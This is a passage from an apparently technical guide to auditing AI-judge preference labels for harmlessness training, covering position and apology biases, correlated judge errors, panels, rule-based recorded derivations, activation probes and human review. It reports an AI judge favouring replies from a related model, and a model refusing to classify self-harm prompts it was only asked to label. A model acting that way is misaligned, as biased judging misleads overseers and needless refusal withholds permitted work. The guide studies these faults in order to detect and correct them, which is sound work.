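Suppose 120 of the 400 pairs contain one reply from a model related to the judge and one from an unrelated model. The judge picks the related model's reply in 78 of these pairs, and that reply is preferred in 60 of the final human labels. The judge disagrees with the human labels on 32 pairs. It picks the related model's reply in 25 of them and the unrelated model's in 7. Without a bias, the split would be about 16 to 16, so a split of 25 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

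The developer should repeat the comparison within each kind of pair before calling this self-preference. A judge that picks refusals more often will seem to favour a related model if that model refuses more often. If the difference remains among pairs of refusals, the developer should have an unrelated judge relabel all pairs from that combination of models. The developer can skip this check when one model wrote both replies in every pair.

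### Counting missing labels

The last check needs no new judge calls. The developer counts the pairs without a valid label in each of the 16 groups to see whether they are concentrated in particular groups.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to classify 200 prompts, and it returned a valid answer for 192. The overall failure rate was 4%, but all eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where the rate was 36%. In those cases the model refused or offered support instead of classifying the prompt. It returned valid answers for 19 self-harm prompts that only looked risky. With only 22 harmful self-harm prompts, the true failure rate for this group could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%, and even 20% would be a serious gap.

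People or another AI judge should supply the missing labels. Reweighting can partly substitute for this. If 380 of 950 pairs in a group have labels, counting each labelled pair 2.5 times in the loss restores the group's influence on training, but the reward model still isn't trained on the other 570 pairs. If the audit sample comes only from labelled pairs, people should also look at some of the unlabelled ones.

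### Which checks share the judge's errors

The swap test and the changed policy compare the judge with itself, so they can miss mistakes that it makes consistently. Altered copies can expose some of these, and so can human labels, as long as the people don't make the same mistakes.

A second AI judge is a weaker check than it seems, because judges tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Researchers express this as a number of effective votes:

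effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

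| Study | Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. In *SynthAVE*, a study of product data for online shops, the correlation was 0.36, so a thousand such judges would count as fewer than 2.8 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Using judges from different companies is therefore better than prompting one model in several ways, but those judges are still far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* finds that shared errors persist across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

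Shared errors also make audit results look too precise. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes. If those votes were independent, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be about 3 percentage points. If the ten votes on each pair are worth only 3.5 independent votes, the margin is about 5 points. The simplest safeguard is to count each pair as one observation, however many judges vote on it.

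None of these correlations comes from a harmlessness dataset, but they could well be as high there, since guard models have missed many of the same harmful responses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Its 42 judges rated text in Indian languages and agreed with one another about as much as people did. On subjective criteria, though, the judges agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Agreement among judges is therefore least trustworthy when the answer is partly a matter of taste, as in comparisons between two refusals.

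### Panels of judges

A panel of AI judges can still do better than any of its members, as the 21-judge panel in *SynthAVE* did. *Safer or Luckier?* found that panels reduced the effect of altered wording on safety comparisons.

The most robust of its three panels took a majority vote among Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Apologies and position still affected the panel, and the members' individual scores suggest why. Llama and Command R Plus both favoured the reply shown first, so they could outvote Sonnet, which favoured the second. Llama and Sonnet also both favoured apologetic copies, so they could outvote Command R Plus, which apologies hardly affected.

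Averaging the judges' probabilities would probably handle the position bias better than counting votes, because one judge's strong preference for one position could offset two judges' weaker preferences for the other. It would do little about the bias on apologies, since no judge on this panel was clearly biased against them.

The panels barely improved agreement with people. The most robust one matched people on 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for Llama alone. On self-harm, the three panels reached 59% or 60%, and the best single judge reached 59%. A panel requires one call per member. It is a reasonable way to correct biases that differ between judges, but it helps little in a harm area that all of them judge badly.

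### Labels with recorded derivations

Lyu and Rahmani take the final choice away from the judge. A model answers ten fixed questions about the prompt and each reply, such as what the topic is, whether the user asks for a method, and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
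3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The reply with the better verdict wins. If the two verdicts are equal, or no rule fits, the pair gets no label.

For the wifi request, the model should record the topic as illegal activity and note that the user wants a method. Under the rules, refusing such a request is justified and answering it is harmful compliance, so the refusal is the preferred response. The system stores the model's answers, the rules that applied and both verdicts. Anyone who disputes the label can see which step to challenge, and a developer who changes a rule can recompute every label without calling the model again.

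A logic-checking program confirmed that no two rules could give conflicting verdicts on the same reply. It also showed that no rule covers 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers. In practice, 465 of 481 pairs received a label, 11 were tied, and five contained a reply that no rule covered.

A more serious weakness was that the model too often recorded that the user wanted step-by-step instructions. Checked against the answers of six human raters on 182 prompts, it made this mistake 43 times and never missed a real request for instructions. The mistake can reverse a label. If a student asks about a sensitive topic for a class, the rules rank an answer above a refusal, but they rank the refusal higher if the model has recorded that the student wants instructions. This affects every pair for that prompt, because all its replies share the same record. Some of the 43 errors may have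 been harmless, since asking for a method triggers the same rules as asking for steps.

Lyu and Rahmani also had the same Llama model judge the pairs directly, with the rules described in its prompt. It chose one reply over the other in 443 pairs, and in 93 of these (21%) its choice was the opposite of the recorded label. They then trained Gemma-4-12B five times on each set of labels. Gemma refused 40.5% of harmless but risky-looking requests after training on the recorded labels and 45.6% after training on the judge's labels. It refused about 85% of toxic requests in both cases.

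This result is promising for reducing needless refusals, but limited. The pairs were selected using the rules, nobody established which of the 93 conflicting labels were right, and refusals were identified by a simple text pattern. After training on the recorded labels, the model's answers were also cut off at the length limit more often, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean better answers.

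The method takes about three model calls per pair, one for the prompt and one for each reply, compared with two for an ordinary judge asked in both orders. Because the model reads each reply alone, the order of the replies can't influence the label. The rules have two drawbacks that matter more than the extra call. Two justified refusals always tie, so the method can't teach a reward model to prefer the more helpful one. The rules also don't test whether an answer is dangerous, so a reply that suggests asking the neighbour for the wifi password could count as harmful compliance unless the model classified it as a refusal. Recorded derivations therefore suit clear policies about what to answer and what to refuse, and a person needs to check the recorded answers in each harm area.

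### Probes on a judge's internal activations

A judge's internal state may contain better information about which reply is better than its verdict does. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on human labels to predict the better reply from these activations. Training the probe does not change the judge.

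*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied 64 open models and compared probes with verdicts for 50 of them on eight sets of human-labelled pairs. The table shows average accuracy on five of the sets, and how well a classifier could predict the human label from the replies' lengths alone.

| Dataset | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
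| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the better answer is designed to look worse and is usually shorter. The judges did worse than chance on these pairs, while the probe was right 85% of the time. Part of the probe's accuracy came from learning that the shorter answer was usually better. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

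The advantage was large where length alone predicted the label. It was small or absent elsewhere, including on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, the two sets closest to harmlessness labelling. With only 256 human labels and four judges, the probe was 59.2% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 66.7% for the plain verdict. Lightly fine-tuning the judges on the same labels raised accuracy to 75.3%. But fully fine-tuning a larger judge on 3,349 labels from four datasets lowered its accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF from 71.6% to 56.9%, so a developer who retrains a judge has to check each harm area again.

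Apologies could mislead a probe in the same way as length, so its training pairs should include harmful replies that apologise and harmless ones that don't.

Running a probe takes little compute. The smallest version for a 24-billion-parameter judge had 41 adjustable numbers and needed two passes per pair, one for each order. But a probe requires access to the judge's activations, which companies that rent out models don't usually provide. It also needs new labels for each kind of data. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 was 29 points less accurate than the judges' verdicts. For harmlessness labels, asking the judge in both orders gives nearly all of the benefit at present.

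### Human review of selected pairs

Having people check all 50,000 pairs would be expensive, so the developer has to choose which ones to review. The obvious choice is close pairs, whose labels are near 0.5. Suppose that after the position correction 5,000 labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and half of them favour the wrong reply, while 8% of the other 45,000 are wrong. Reviewing 2,000 close pairs would correct about 1,000 labels, compared with about 244 for 2,000 pairs chosen at random.

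Counting corrected labels is misleading, however, if the developer trains on soft labels. A wrong label of 0.45 pulls the reward model towards a score gap of only 0.20, whereas a wrong label of 0.05 pulls it towards a gap of 2.94. The 3,600 confident mistakes therefore do far more damage than the close ones, but reviewers who check only close pairs won't find any of them.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people carefully verify one set of preference pairs, and AI judges label others using the human preferences as a guide. The team trains a reward model on the AI labels, then searches the unverified pool for pairs similar to those the model gets wrong or has low confidence on, and labels them next. In a later stage, a second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, helps select further pairs without more human work.

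For harmlessness, the developer could start from the mistakes found in the audit. If the judge confidently preferred a reply that apologised and then gave hacking instructions, people should review other pairs in which a reply apologises and then continues at length. This method can only find mistakes that resemble known ones, so some of the 2,000 labels, perhaps 400, should go to randomly chosen pairs.

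Human labels can also show how far to trust the AI labels as a whole. Cai and colleagues analyse this for rankings of N chatbots based on n human comparisons. The expected error, measured as extra loss, is approximately

human labels alone: (N − 1) / (2n)

human labels anchored to the judges' shared ranking: 1 / (2n) + Δ

where Δ is the error caused by real differences between the judges' ranking and people's preferences. With 11 chatbots and 100 human comparisons, the judges help if Δ is below 0.045. With 1,000 comparisons, they help only if it is below 0.0045. The formulas don't apply directly to labels for individual pairs, but the same trade-off should hold: as human labels accumulate in a harm area, the AI labels there deserve less weight.

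### Deciding what to do with the labels

The developer should set aside part of the human-labelled sample while choosing remedies, then use that part to test the corrected labels. Otherwise, a remedy may look good only because it fits the pairs used to choose it.

| Fault found | Decision | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change no more after a swap than on a plain rerun | Keep | Store soft labels, so that close pairs have little influence |
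| Verdicts follow position | Relabel | Ask in both orders and combine the probabilities |
| An apology decides between similar replies | Relabel | Ask a narrower question, then repeat the altered-copy test |
| Apologetic harmful replies often beat harmless ones, whatever the question | Discard | Replace the labels with human ones where the budget allows |
| Verdicts ignore the written safety policy on one subject | Relabel | Ask factual questions and apply the policy in code, or use specialists |
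| The judge favours a related model | Relabel | Use an unrelated judge for pairs from that combination of models |
| Labels are missing mainly for harmful text | Relabel | Use people or another judge, and never record the gaps as ties |
| Labels are missing at random within a group | Reweight | Count the remaining pairs more heavily |
| One kind of pair dominates the dataset | Reweight | Raise the weight of the rarer kinds, or collect more of them |
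| The judge disagrees with people who agree with one another | Relabel | Use people, or a judge that passes in that harm area |
| People disagree with one another as well | Discard | Leave the pairs out until the policy settles them |
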